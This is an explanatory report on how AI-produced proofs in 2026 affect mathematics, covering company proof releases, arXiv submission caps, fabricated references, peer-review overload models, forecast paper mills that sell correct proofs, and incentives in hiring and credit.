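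Credit for earlier work remained a problem. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Their criticism resembled the August complaint and came after AGMAI had asked companies to search the literature for related ideas.

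### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's announcements have mostly covered fewer problems at a time. In August and September it announced progress on the Riemann hypothesis and a difficult calculation in quantum field theory. A post on the blog site Planet Musings called the calculation a significant accomplishment that surprised experts, but the blogger knew of no fundamental new physical insight from it and thought the media had over-hyped it.

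The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a named mathematician working with Claude, and he described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The first version was 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his computer checks confirmed both. Someone reading one line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need about 23 years to read the first version and about five weeks to read the second.

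More than 99% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, compared with 60% in Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing code.

Anthropic competes for attention too. After OpenAI's August release, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that this claim needs a like-for-like public comparison. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography, which cost $100,000 in tokens, that told Claude not to look for "low hanging fruit". A company can therefore ask for difficult findings when it uses a model, whatever reward trained the model.

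Google has announced mathematical advances too, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Google's Aletheia system also took part in First Proof, where mathematicians chose the problems.

### Are the companies rewarding count over understanding?

More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. AGMAI also urged companies not to treat results as marketing for their models, because the burden falls on the mathematical community. Signal Desk describes part of this burden as unpaid peer review at industrial volume.

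OpenAI has commercial reasons to publicise mathematics. Information Age suggests that hard proofs may make people more likely to believe the company is close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. This could help its planned stock market launch, at a valuation it reportedly hopes will reach up to $1.4 trillion. The blogger tasmin argues in *Mathematicians need to act* that every such press release enriches AI companies' shareholders. These are reasonable inferences from the companies' interests, but not direct evidence of why OpenAI released so much at once.

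Some details of the October release don't fit well with the charge that OpenAI was pursuing volume. Its announcement gives neither the number of manuscripts nor the number of problems. Journalists found both figures in the repository. By Leech and colleagues' count, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in an AI-generated ranking, and these make up nearly a quarter of the release. OpenAI could have chosen easier problems if it had wanted only a high count.

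A broader tally from early December also shows that AI has solved problems mathematicians care about. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

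In the same tally, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This does not support the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can settle a question without developing any theory. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, in the October release, although the two counts probably include many of the same results.

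The share of counterexamples is a poor measure of insight. A general proof may be a long calculation that teaches nobody anything, while the unit-distance counterexample contained an idea that other mathematicians adapted within weeks. How often papers mention a problem is also a poor measure, because some problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are famous because many theorems assume their answer. Proving the assumed answer makes those theorems unconditional, which is useful even if few people can follow the proof.

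The criticism that the results are trivial is therefore weak. There is a stronger case that companies neglect understanding, since OpenAI chose to publish hundreds of manuscripts and leave better exposition for later releases. Lichtman, whose talk had announced Gauss's thousandfold increase in code, is more optimistic. He told The Verge that the October proofs use existing techniques in ingenious ways, which suggests that more problems were within reach than experts had thought. Proofs built from familiar techniques may also be easier for experts to understand.

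Later work by other people would show how much they are digesting these results. In August OpenAI listed five follow-up papers to its May result. If each of the 372 problems led to as many, mathematicians would have to write 1,860 papers. Most results don't deserve that much attention, but choosing the ones that do also takes expert time. Leech and colleagues found one follow-up to the zeta-function manuscript within days. Four other manuscripts in the release cite it, but this is weaker evidence of its value because OpenAI's models wrote most of them.

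### What a release can reveal about training

The mix of proofs in a published collection may not match the model's preferences, because the collection includes only proofs that survived selection. Suppose that half of the 4,000 problems can be solved by calculation and the other half need a new concept. If the model solves 14% of the first kind and 4.6% of the second, it produces 280 calculations and 92 conceptual proofs. About three quarters of the release would then be calculations, even if the model always chose a conceptual proof when it could find one.

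A full list of failed problems would help researchers detect this effect, because they could compare success rates on different kinds of problem. If the success rate on conceptual problems were low, they still couldn't tell whether training had rewarded calculation or finding new concepts was simply harder.

As with the First Proof solutions, unclear writing could come from the prompt or from haste as well as from the reward. AGMAI strongly encourages companies to publish the model's first outputs alongside the cleaned-up papers. Comparing the two would show how much the rewriting changed. If companies also published the prompts, outsiders could test whether asking the same model for the main idea produces a clearer proof. Neither test would work on a model that only OpenAI can run.

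The ten reasoning summaries are of little help. They cover fewer than 3% of the problems, and Leech and colleagues object to calling them "reasoning traces" because they compress the model's attempts. A summary could describe a neat path to an idea that the model reached after many failed calculations, and its clarity could come from whatever wrote the summary rather than from the model's reasoning.

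Even a release with full prompts and outputs would not show what the model was rewarded for in training. OpenAI describes its work on open problems as evaluation during development, which does not necessarily mean that the model was rewarded for solving them. The critic Gary Marcus, quoted by eWeek, points out that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice. This makes it well suited to reinforcement learning and a good source of results that a company can advertise. A company might reward correct proofs for either reason, and the published theorems could look the same.

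## Evidence from publication records and peer review

Publication records cover everyone who writes papers, not just what one company chose to release, so they can show whether output is growing across a field and whether referees are keeping up. However, they mostly reflect people's incentives rather than the rewards used to train AI models, and those incentives were already causing problems before AI models could prove research theorems.

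### Inflated counts before capable AI

In November 2023, Clarivate, a company that sells research data, dropped mathematics from its yearly list of highly cited researchers. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) quotes part of Clarivate's explanation, that mathematics is "a highly fractionated research domain" in which only a few people work on each specialty. Clarivate also pointed out that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, which makes their statistics easy to manipulate. If ten people each write three papers a year and cite the same colleague in all of them, that colleague gains 30 citations a year, which could be enough to look eminent in a small specialty even if nobody outside the group reads the work.

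A university in Taiwan had the most top mathematicians in Clarivate's count for 2019, although it did not offer mathematics as a subject. A working group of the International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics reported this example. Ilka Agricola and five colleagues published the group's findings in 2025 in *Fraudulent publishing in the mathematical sciences*, followed by a set of recommendations.

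In *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, Schubotz and Solovej (2025) summarise the group's report for European mathematicians. They list three practices that are eroding trust in research: manipulating publication and citation statistics, publishing in predatory journals (which take authors' fees but do little refereeing), and buying authorship of papers produced by businesses known as paper mills. They ask mathematicians to report serious irregularities and suggest using the database zbMATH Open to help identify sound journals.

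Papers in predatory journals seem to add more to their authors' publication lists than to later research. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026) examined the reference files of papers posted in 2025. A paper that cited an article in a predatory journal mentioned it 1.46 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for an article in a legitimate journal. The difference is modest, and the paper treats it as a first measurement that doesn't support any particular explanation.

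*Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* also discusses a book whose contributors blame evaluation systems more than individual dishonesty. If jobs and funding depend on publication counts, even honest researchers have a reason to raise them. These counts had therefore already become a target in the field before AI arrived, so AI did not cause every bad paper published since.

### Submissions through 2026

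Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a website for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Its monthly totals cover mathematics, physics, computer science and several other fields. The September figures come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and the October figure comes from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

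| Month | Submissions to arXiv, all fields |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions to arXiv grew about 10% a year in the eight years to 2024, doubling over that period. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did. That difference is a crude estimate of the extra papers, and it doesn't show that AI was responsible for all of them. Growth also varies by subject. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold over those two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

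In mathematics, the increase has been greatest in fields such as combinatorics, the study of finite structures and ways of counting them. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, reports that monthly submissions in the most affected fields have almost doubled since 2025. His chart for combinatorics, which runs to August 2026, shows no levelling off. Algebraic geometry has grown less, but it seemed to be following the same pattern in the last month or two of his data.

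This timing fits the spread of capable AI. Many problems in combinatorics are short to state and need little specialised theory, so it is a likely field for AI to affect early. But the number of papers could also double because twice as many people are writing, because the same people are proving twice as much, or because they are splitting the same results into smaller papers. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author at open repositories, so new authors can't be the whole explanation. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, says he doesn't know how much of the rise comes from low-quality papers and how much from faster problem solving, though he expects both contribute.

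Harlev's own work shows why paper counts are a poor measure of insight. He used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, and checked that the proof was correct. He and his adviser then spent three weeks rewriting it until they felt they had found the right idea and made the new parts stand out. The work would have counted as one paper on arXiv with or without the rewriting.

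Preprint totals may also exaggerate the pressure on journals. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found signs of AI writing in 25–50% of economics working papers by the summer of 2026. He also found clear growth in the number of working papers, though in June he had argued that the number of economics papers had not exploded. The figures he collected from journal editors and conferences showed a less dramatic rise in submissions. Preprints may take time to reach journals, or authors may be posting papers they don't intend to publish elsewhere.

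### Caps, bans and a three-week pause

The 40,363 submissions in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Avasthi adds that a submitter may have only three active submissions at a time and that rejected papers count towards the total. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

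The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit, so that three co-authors could post six joint papers a month. Submissions rose by a further 4% in October, the first month of the limit, but one month's total can't show how many papers there would have been without the limit.

Avasthi objects to the principle behind the cap, arguing that it ties the amount of science entering the record each month to the time volunteers can spare rather than to the amount of science being done. A researcher who works with AI agents may go from question to result in days, and Avasthi sees no reason to treat that work as less human or less valuable. The cap does delay useful work for a mathematician with five good theorems, but it also gives them a reason to combine related results into one longer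 paper, which might help readers.

arXiv punishes carelessness separately. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist or leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers.

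Invented references are common enough to make a ban on authors who submit AI content difficult to enforce. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the ban but doubted that it could work with thousands of papers a year containing such references.

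The problem also appears in published papers. Researchers at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026, according to The Next Web. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is a tenfold increase in about three years, although the 2026 rate is still below 0.4%.

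These rules catch papers that nobody read before posting. They don't affect a correct proof with genuine references and no discernible idea.

At least one mathematical journal, *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, stopped taking new manuscripts for a time, from 19 October to 8 November 2026, as Sargsyan announced in *ESAIM* (2026) for the publisher, EDP Sciences. The editors wanted time to review the journal's scope, its guidance on AI and how it handles a rise in submissions that they attributed largely to AI. Authors could still send revisions, and refereeing of earlier submissions continued.

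Other accounts have overstated the extent of the closure. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, writes that several journals suspended the evaluation of new manuscripts entirely, but cites only *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*. Sargsyan names five other probability and statistics journals, including *Bernoulli* and the *Electronic Journal of Probability*, as partners in a coordinated initiative. The announcement gives closing dates only for *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, so it is not evidence that all six closed.

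Other fields have chosen quotas or statements of principle. Harlev cites new submission quotas at the machine-learning conference ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The American Journal of Political Science introduced a cap in November through its *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), citing AI as the reason. More than 30 journals of international relations have signed IA over AI, which commits them to valuing human intellectual work over AI in what they publish.

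*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has also given clear writing more weight in its acceptance criteria. This is the only one of these measures that rewards something close to insight. A quota limits how many papers an author can submit, but it doesn't require authors to spend the time they save on explaining their results.

### When polished prose stops signalling quality

Editors and readers who lack time to check a paper often judge it partly by its writing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*), Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing is still a reliable guide to a paper's quality. They collected more than two million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). They built a detector of AI-assisted writing by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with text written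 by a language model, and used it to estimate when each author began to use a language model. They then compared that author's output before and after with the output of similar authors who had not started.

After authors adopted a language model, their output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on the other two servers. The increase ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% across fields and groups of authors, and was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0% to 89.3%). Many of them write in English as a second language, so part of the extra output probably reflects the removal of an unfair obstacle rather than a fall in standards.

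Kusumegi and colleagues then scored the complexity of the writing and tracked which preprints later appeared in journals. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. This relationship reversed for AI-assisted papers, where the most complex prose was linked to a lower chance of publication. Complex prose used to take effort and skill, and researchers who put these into their writing tended to put them into their research too. A language model can now produce such prose for any paper with almost no effort from the researcher.

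This is a clear case of a measure losing its link with quality, and it happened without anyone training a model to deceive referees. But the detector makes mistakes, and researchers may start using AI just when they have several projects to write up, which would exaggerate AI's estimated effect on output. Journal publication is also only a rough measure of quality. The data end in June 2024, before models could supply publishable proofs, so they reflect the use of AI as a writing aid.

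Polished text can also mislead mathematicians by hiding the hard step in an argument. They have to find that step to judge the work, whereas biologists who see through the prose can still look at the data. Tao argues that rough writing used to show where the hard step was.

### More papers per person, fewer topics overall

Researchers can each gain from AI while their field as a whole becomes narrower. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026, *Nature*) examines 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology for this pattern. The researchers used a language model to identify which papers had used AI methods, and checked its classifications against experts' labels.

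| What Hao and colleagues measured | Difference associated with AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published by each scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received by each scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a scientist leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics that papers cover | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among follow-up papers | 22% lower |

The researchers measured the range of topics by placing papers on a map, with similar papers close together, and comparing how far samples of AI papers and other papers spread out. The AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. The drop in engagement means that papers building on the same AI work were less connected to one another, so they looked more like separate additions to a popular subject than a developing conversation.

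The individual advantages in the table are averages for researchers who chose to use AI, who may also have had more money, larger research groups or more fashionable subjects. The study covers decades of papers and many kinds of machine learning, most of it older than chatbots, and it leaves out mathematics. A difference of 4.63% in the range of topics is small. It would matter more if it grew as adoption spread, but the figure doesn't show that it will.

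By contrast, Kusumegi and colleagues found that users of language models tended to draw on a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can help researchers find unfamiliar reading while the tools and data they depend on still draw them towards the same problems.

Submission counts could eventually show whether mathematics is narrowing. Suppose two fields each produce 500 papers a month, and one doubles its output while the other grows by 30%. The first field's share of their combined output rises from 50% to 61%, even though both grew. Combinatorics and algebraic geometry could be at an early stage of such a shift. If algebraic geometry catches up, as Harlev expects of fields where AI still struggles, the shift will have been temporary.

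More output can also move the bottleneck to testing. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

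The survey relies on people's impressions, and Google sells the kind of tools it asked about. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a scientist with 20 good ideas and time to test five is better off than one with five ideas. But the backlog fits Codreanu and colleagues' conclusion that when early stages speed up, later ones such as testing and checking become the constraint. In mathematics, AI can often do the testing too, by finding a proof. The backlog then consists of proofs that nobody has refereed, explained or connected to the rest of the subject.

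### A model of overloaded refereeing

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when papers arrive faster than referees can check them. Their January 2026 paper compares the work that submissions require with the capacity to do it:

Λ = R × C / B

In Λ = RC/B, R is the number of submissions in a given period, C is the time needed to check one, and B is the total time available for checking. Suppose that a careful report takes 20 hours and a journal's referees have 2,000 hours a month. With 100 submissions a month, Λ is 1 and the referees can check everything, but with 200, Λ is 2 and they can check only half. The share checked, q, is 1/Λ, or 1 when Λ is below 1.

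You et al. calculate the cost C by dividing the time a check takes by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the evidence settles the question. A proof that takes 100 hours to check and leaves no doubt has a cost of 100. A noisy experiment that takes 20 hours to assess but settles only a tenth of the question has a cost of 200. A difficult proof can therefore have a lower cost C than a simple experiment.

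When referees cannot check a paper, they judge it by appearance, which the model represents as the paper's true value plus a random error. Let r be the variance of that error divided by the variance of the true value. The correlation between the scores that papers receive and their true value is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

Authors respond by dividing their effort between substance and appearance. Devoting a share e to substance raises their score by f(e), and devoting the rest to appearance raises it by (1 − q)γ(1 − e), where γ measures how effective effort on appearance is. Authors therefore add substance until its marginal benefit, f′(e), falls to (1 − q)γ. If (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), even the first hour spent on substance adds no more to the score than an hour spent on appearance, so the best choice is e = 0.

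The table gives a worked example with r = 1 and f(e) = e − e²/2, which has diminishing returns. In the last column, AI makes work on appearance twice as effective.

| Submissions a month | Share checked | Correlation of score with value | Effort on substance, γ = 0.8 | Effort on substance, γ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| 400 | 25% | 0.80 | 40% | 0% |

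In the bottom row, scores still correlate with value at 0.80, although authors no longer gain from working on substance. You and colleagues conclude that a journal can keep its reputation for some time after the incentives behind it have failed.

The formula for the correlation assumes that every score is a blend of checking and impression. If referees instead check some papers fully and others not at all, (1 − q)² becomes (1 − q). With half the papers checked, the correlation in the example falls from 0.89 to 0.82. Scores become unreliable somewhat sooner, but the argument is otherwise the same.

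A more serious limitation is that authors in the model care only about their scores. Many mathematicians would spend three weeks improving a proof, as Harlev did, whether or not a referee noticed. Readers also find errors after publication, and authors known for empty papers may lose more from that reputation than they gain from one good score. You et al. call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability", but it follows only if submissions keep growing, checking capacity stays fixed and nothing else restrains authors. They did not fit the model to data from any journal.

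The model still helps explain the new rules. A cap lowers R, and a three-week pause reduces it to zero for that period without adding to B. Neither changes the effort needed to check a paper.

### Can AI lower the cost of checking?

To address the problem, You and colleagues propose using AI to check papers. They oppose systems that imitate human reviews or predict referees' scores, because those scores already depend partly on appearance, and readily available reviews would make it easier to tune a paper until it scored well. They want AI to produce evidence that a referee can inspect. It could list a paper's main claims and the support for each, rerun its code, repeat experiments with different random settings, or search for counterexamples.

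They also propose that journals audit a random sample of accepted papers. If an exaggerated claim gains an author one point when it goes unnoticed, and a journal audits 5% of its papers, the penalty has to exceed 19 points for exaggeration to lose points on average. Rare audits therefore deter people only if the penalty for being caught is severe.

Formal proof checking gives mathematics a better way to reduce refereeing time than most fields have. Suppose a referee spends 15 of 20 hours checking steps and 5 judging whether the result is new and interesting. If the author supplies a Lean proof and the referee needs one hour to confirm that its formal statement matches the theorem, the review takes 6 hours. Referees could then review 333 papers a month in the same 2,000 hours, instead of 100. With 400 submissions, they could check 83% of them, and even with γ at 1.6, authors would put 73%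 of their effort into substance rather than none.

So the reply is sound for correctness, at least when a formal proof is available. Without one, AI checking is less dependable. Kong et al. found that many graders accept flawed proofs, and You et al. cite experiments in which automatic review generators barely reacted when researchers inserted faulty reasoning. You et al. also mention a trial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, where an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but accepted invented justifications. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with CSPaper, an AI review service, and so have a commercial interest in the remedy. You et al. do answer the opposing view, that journals should keep AI out of refereeing because of bias and confidentiality, but their answer relies on human capacity staying fixed.

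You et al. define the value of a mathematics paper as correctness together with conceptual novelty. Lean checks only correctness. A journal that saved 14 hours on every paper could use them to ask whether the proof explains anything, or it could accept three times as many papers and spend no longer on each one's ideas. In the second case, faster checking would increase the number of correct papers without giving authors any more reason to explain them.

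Lehalle argues that judging ideas was already most of a referee's work. In his experience, the longest discussions with editors were not about errors. One was about whether to split a paper that combined a theory with its application, and another was about whether to present an argument in terms of probability or differential equations. He quotes the mathematician André Joyal, who predicted in 2018 that once computers checked proofs, the referee's job would be to decide whether a result is interesting, and who thought this would be a better job.

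Two anecdotes from one author can't establish how referees in general spend their time, and the split of 15 and 5 hours above is only an illustration. The time saved by Lean proofs depends heavily on the real split. If referees spend 15 of their 20 hours on ideas and only 5 on steps, a Lean proof that takes an hour to match to the paper saves 4 hours. Capacity then rises from 100 papers a month to 125, which would not absorb a doubling of submissions.

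### A forecast of paper mills that sell correct proofs

Existing paper mills mostly sell fabricated or worthless research, which a careful referee can reject. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) warns of a business that could sell good mathematics. One program would pick out questions that mathematicians consider important, others would try to answer them, and another would formalise the proofs to filter out errors. The company would then sell authorship of the results that passed. The paper is a forecast and doesn't report any such company.

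He cites an estimate that existing paper mills account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. In informal conversations at two meetings in 2026, he described the scheme to experts, hoping to hear that it was impossible. Some thought it plausible within a few years and could not think of a way for journals to detect it. Each step is now at least partly feasible. OpenAI's October results cost so little to produce that a mill with similar technology could afford many failures.

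Such a mill would get around the usual defences. A referee would find a correct proof of a worthwhile theorem, and a Lean check would only confirm that the proof is correct. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't help, because the buyer could rewrite the paper. Journals don't require authors to show that they did the work, or even that they know what is in the paper.

The buyer's publication list would then mislead everyone who relied on it, even though each theorem on it was true. This is why Dolores-Cuenca considers the scheme harmful even if it produces knowledge. The effect on readers would depend largely on what the buyer did with the proof. Someone who bought a theorem to add a line to a CV would have little reason to look for the idea behind it or answer questions about it later.

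Tao's test is whether the authors could give an expert-level talk on the result. It would expose buyers who had learned nothing, but Dolores-Cuenca points out that people also give poor talks because they are nervous, inexperienced or speaking a foreign language. A buyer could also pass by studying the proof until they understood it. They would still be claiming credit for work they had not done, but at least one person would be able to explain the theorem.

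## Careers, credit and proposals for reform

A hiring committee used to be able to infer from a good theorem that the applicant understood the subject well enough to prove it. If an AI model found the proof, the result is still true, but the applicant may not understand it. Applicants can get such a proof without a paper mill by prompting a model themselves.

### A model of effort and hiring

Young researchers must choose between studying a field deeply and using AI to write more papers, while departments must decide how much weight to give to papers and to understanding. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) treats this as a game because each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

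The game has three kinds of applicants. High-potential applicants write many papers however they study. Medium-potential applicants write many papers if they study shallowly with AI, but only a few if they study deeply. Deep study always leads to understanding, but it takes more effort than shallow study, especially for medium-potential applicants. Low-potential applicants have no choice to make, and they have few papers and no understanding.

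Departments see only whether an applicant has many papers and whether they passed a test, such as an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and others fail with probability τ. A job is worth W to an applicant, but any deep study takes the applicant effort. A hire is worth A to a department if they have many papers, plus B if they understand the field. Rejecting an applicant is worth r to the department.

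In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, and departments interpret each signal correctly given what applicants actually do. In Pal and Park's worked example, 30 of every 100 applicants have high potential, 50 medium and 20 low. The test catches 90% of those who don't understand, W and r are both 1, and deep study costs 0.2 for high-potential applicants and 0.4 for medium-potential ones. Now let A be 0.6 and B be 1.2, so that papers alone don't justify hiring someone but understanding does. Four different equilibria are then possible:

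| Who studies deeply | Whom departments hire | Hired per 100 applicants | Hires who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 0 | – |
| High potential only | Those with many papers who pass | 35 | 86% |
| High and medium potential | Everyone who passes | 82 | 98% |
| Medium potential only | Those with few papers who pass | 52 | 96% |

In the second row, all 30 high-potential applicants pass, and so do 5 of the 50 medium-potential applicants who relied on AI. A hire from this group is worth 0.6 + 1.2 × 30/35, or about 1.63, to the department, more than the 1 it gets from a rejection. High-potential applicants get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from deep study and only 0.1 on average from shallow study. A medium-potential applicant who studied deeply would have too few papers to be considered, so it is better for them to use AI and hope to pass by luck.

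In the first row, nobody studies deeply, so everyone who passes does so by luck, and departments ignore the test and reject everyone. An applicant who did study deeply would look just like the lucky ones and be rejected too, so no one has a reason to do it. Pal and Park conclude that valuing understanding isn't enough to make anyone acquire it, and that departments would have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding it.

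The last row shows what Pal and Park call reverse sorting. Departments expect high-potential applicants to use AI, so they treat a long publication list as a sign of shallow study. High-potential applicants write many papers even if they study deeply, so deep study can't help them.

If A rises to 1 or more, only one equilibrium remains, in which departments hire all 80 applicants with many papers and none of the 80 understands the field. A better test would change nothing, because departments would still hire those who failed it.

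In an extended version of the model, AI lets high-potential applicants write twice as much as before. If A, the weight departments give to output, is 0.6, that output is worth 1.2 to a department, so it hires these applicants whatever their test result and they stop studying deeply. Even a test with 99% accuracy wouldn't lead them to study deeply again. Lowering A to 0.4 could, because the same output would then be worth only 0.8. Pal and Park suggest that limits on the number of papers lower A, while oral defences make the test more accurate.

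Pal and Park also simulated populations in which applicants and departments copy whoever is currently doing better. These populations often settled into a state where nobody studied deeply, particularly when the test was inaccurate. In the extended version, departments could also drift into a rule of accepting very long publication lists, because the rule did them no harm while no applicant had such a list. They therefore recommend that departments announce in advance that volume alone will not get anyone a job.

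The results depend on some strong assumptions, including that applicants care only about the job. If 4 of the 30 high-potential applicants studied deeply out of curiosity, they would all pass the test, along with about 7.6 of the other 76 applicants with many papers. Just over a third of those passing would then understand the field, which would make hiring them worth about 1.01 and end the trap. With a test that catches only half of those who don't understand, ending the trap would take 16 curious applicants. A more accurate test therefore reduces the number of curious applicants needed.

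Reverse sorting would also disappear if applicants could leave papers off their CVs, because high-potential applicants who had studied deeply could then look like medium-potential ones. The model also includes no learning from working with AI. Pal and Park cite a study of competitive programmers in which AI-style practice was associated with weaker skill growth in some groups and stronger performance in others.

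### The theorem economy

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, describes theorems as the profession's currency in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Mathematicians created much of their value by inventing concepts, he writes, but "only theorems could put bread on the table". This worked because solving a famous conjecture almost always required a new concept, so the person rewarded for the proof had usually invented a concept too.

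Bessis uses his own career as an example. He became known for solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The solution depended on a definition from another of his preprints, which he considers his most innovative work and never submitted to a journal. If a model had proved the conjecture by some other route, he would not have received the credit that rewarded his work on the definition.

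He blames what he calls the honour code of mathematicians, under which definitions earn no credit and exposition counts against its author. He quotes G. H. Hardy's remark that exposition is "work for second-rate minds". But he also thinks the code kept mathematics unusually fair, because judging people by their theorems left less room for favouritism.

Claiming a result discourages others from explaining it. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem in the last line of the last slide of a talk, and never wrote it up. He later realised that he had left no incentive for anyone else to do so. He sees the same problem in Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing proof, because the company already had the credit for being first and little reward remained for tidying up the code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him asking what incentive anyone will have to "sort out the mess" after an AI result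 goes viral.

Bessis also expects AI to benefit from what he calls the Overhang, the stock of results that would follow if someone connected ideas already in the literature. One mathematician states a problem, a second invents a concept, and a third gets the credit for noticing that the concept solves the problem. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, so a model trained on all of them has a great advantage in the third role. In the past, the third person usually added new concepts and problems too. Bessis worries that people will keep adding to the stock while the rewards go to AI.

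In an essay written a few weeks after the sphere-packing announcement, he imagined a company producing a 2,000,000-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. The real proof came sooner, and its first version was more than eight times as long.

A mathematics professor who commented on the essay wrote that colleagues didn't seem to follow the honour code, perhaps because the professor wasn't trying to settle famous conjectures. Bessis's account may therefore fit the most competitive departments best.

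### Are good problems running out?

Researchers need problems to work on as well as credit for solving them. In September Tao (2026) warned on the social network Mastodon that people are using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He compared this to a country surrounded by sea but running short of drinking water. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but most such problems teach nothing. A good one must be hard enough to require new ideas, within reach of known techniques, and connected to other questions.

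Mathematicians used to judge which problems were promising partly by how difficult they were. Tao argues that they can no longer do so in many areas because AI has flattened the differences in difficulty. It would help to know which problems AI can't solve, but companies rarely disclose their failures. A list of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve before the October release would be a useful, if temporary, guide to what remains hard.

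Two days later, Tao described what is lost when a model goes straight for the answer. Mathematicians used to reach solutions slowly and playfully, even if they told funders only about the result. With AI, the problem gets solved "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". This would explain how problems could become scarce, since people would no longer find new ones while working on old ones. He gives no measurements, though, and AI results can also lead to new questions, as the unit-distance counterexample did.

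After the Navier–Stokes dispute, Tao also fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. In a simple example of why they might, a mathematician has a 40% chance of finishing a project alone and a 60% chance after sharing the idea, because colleagues help. If somebody with a powerful model finishes a shared project first with probability p, the mathematician's chance after sharing is 0.6(1 − p), which is higher than 40% only if p is below one third.

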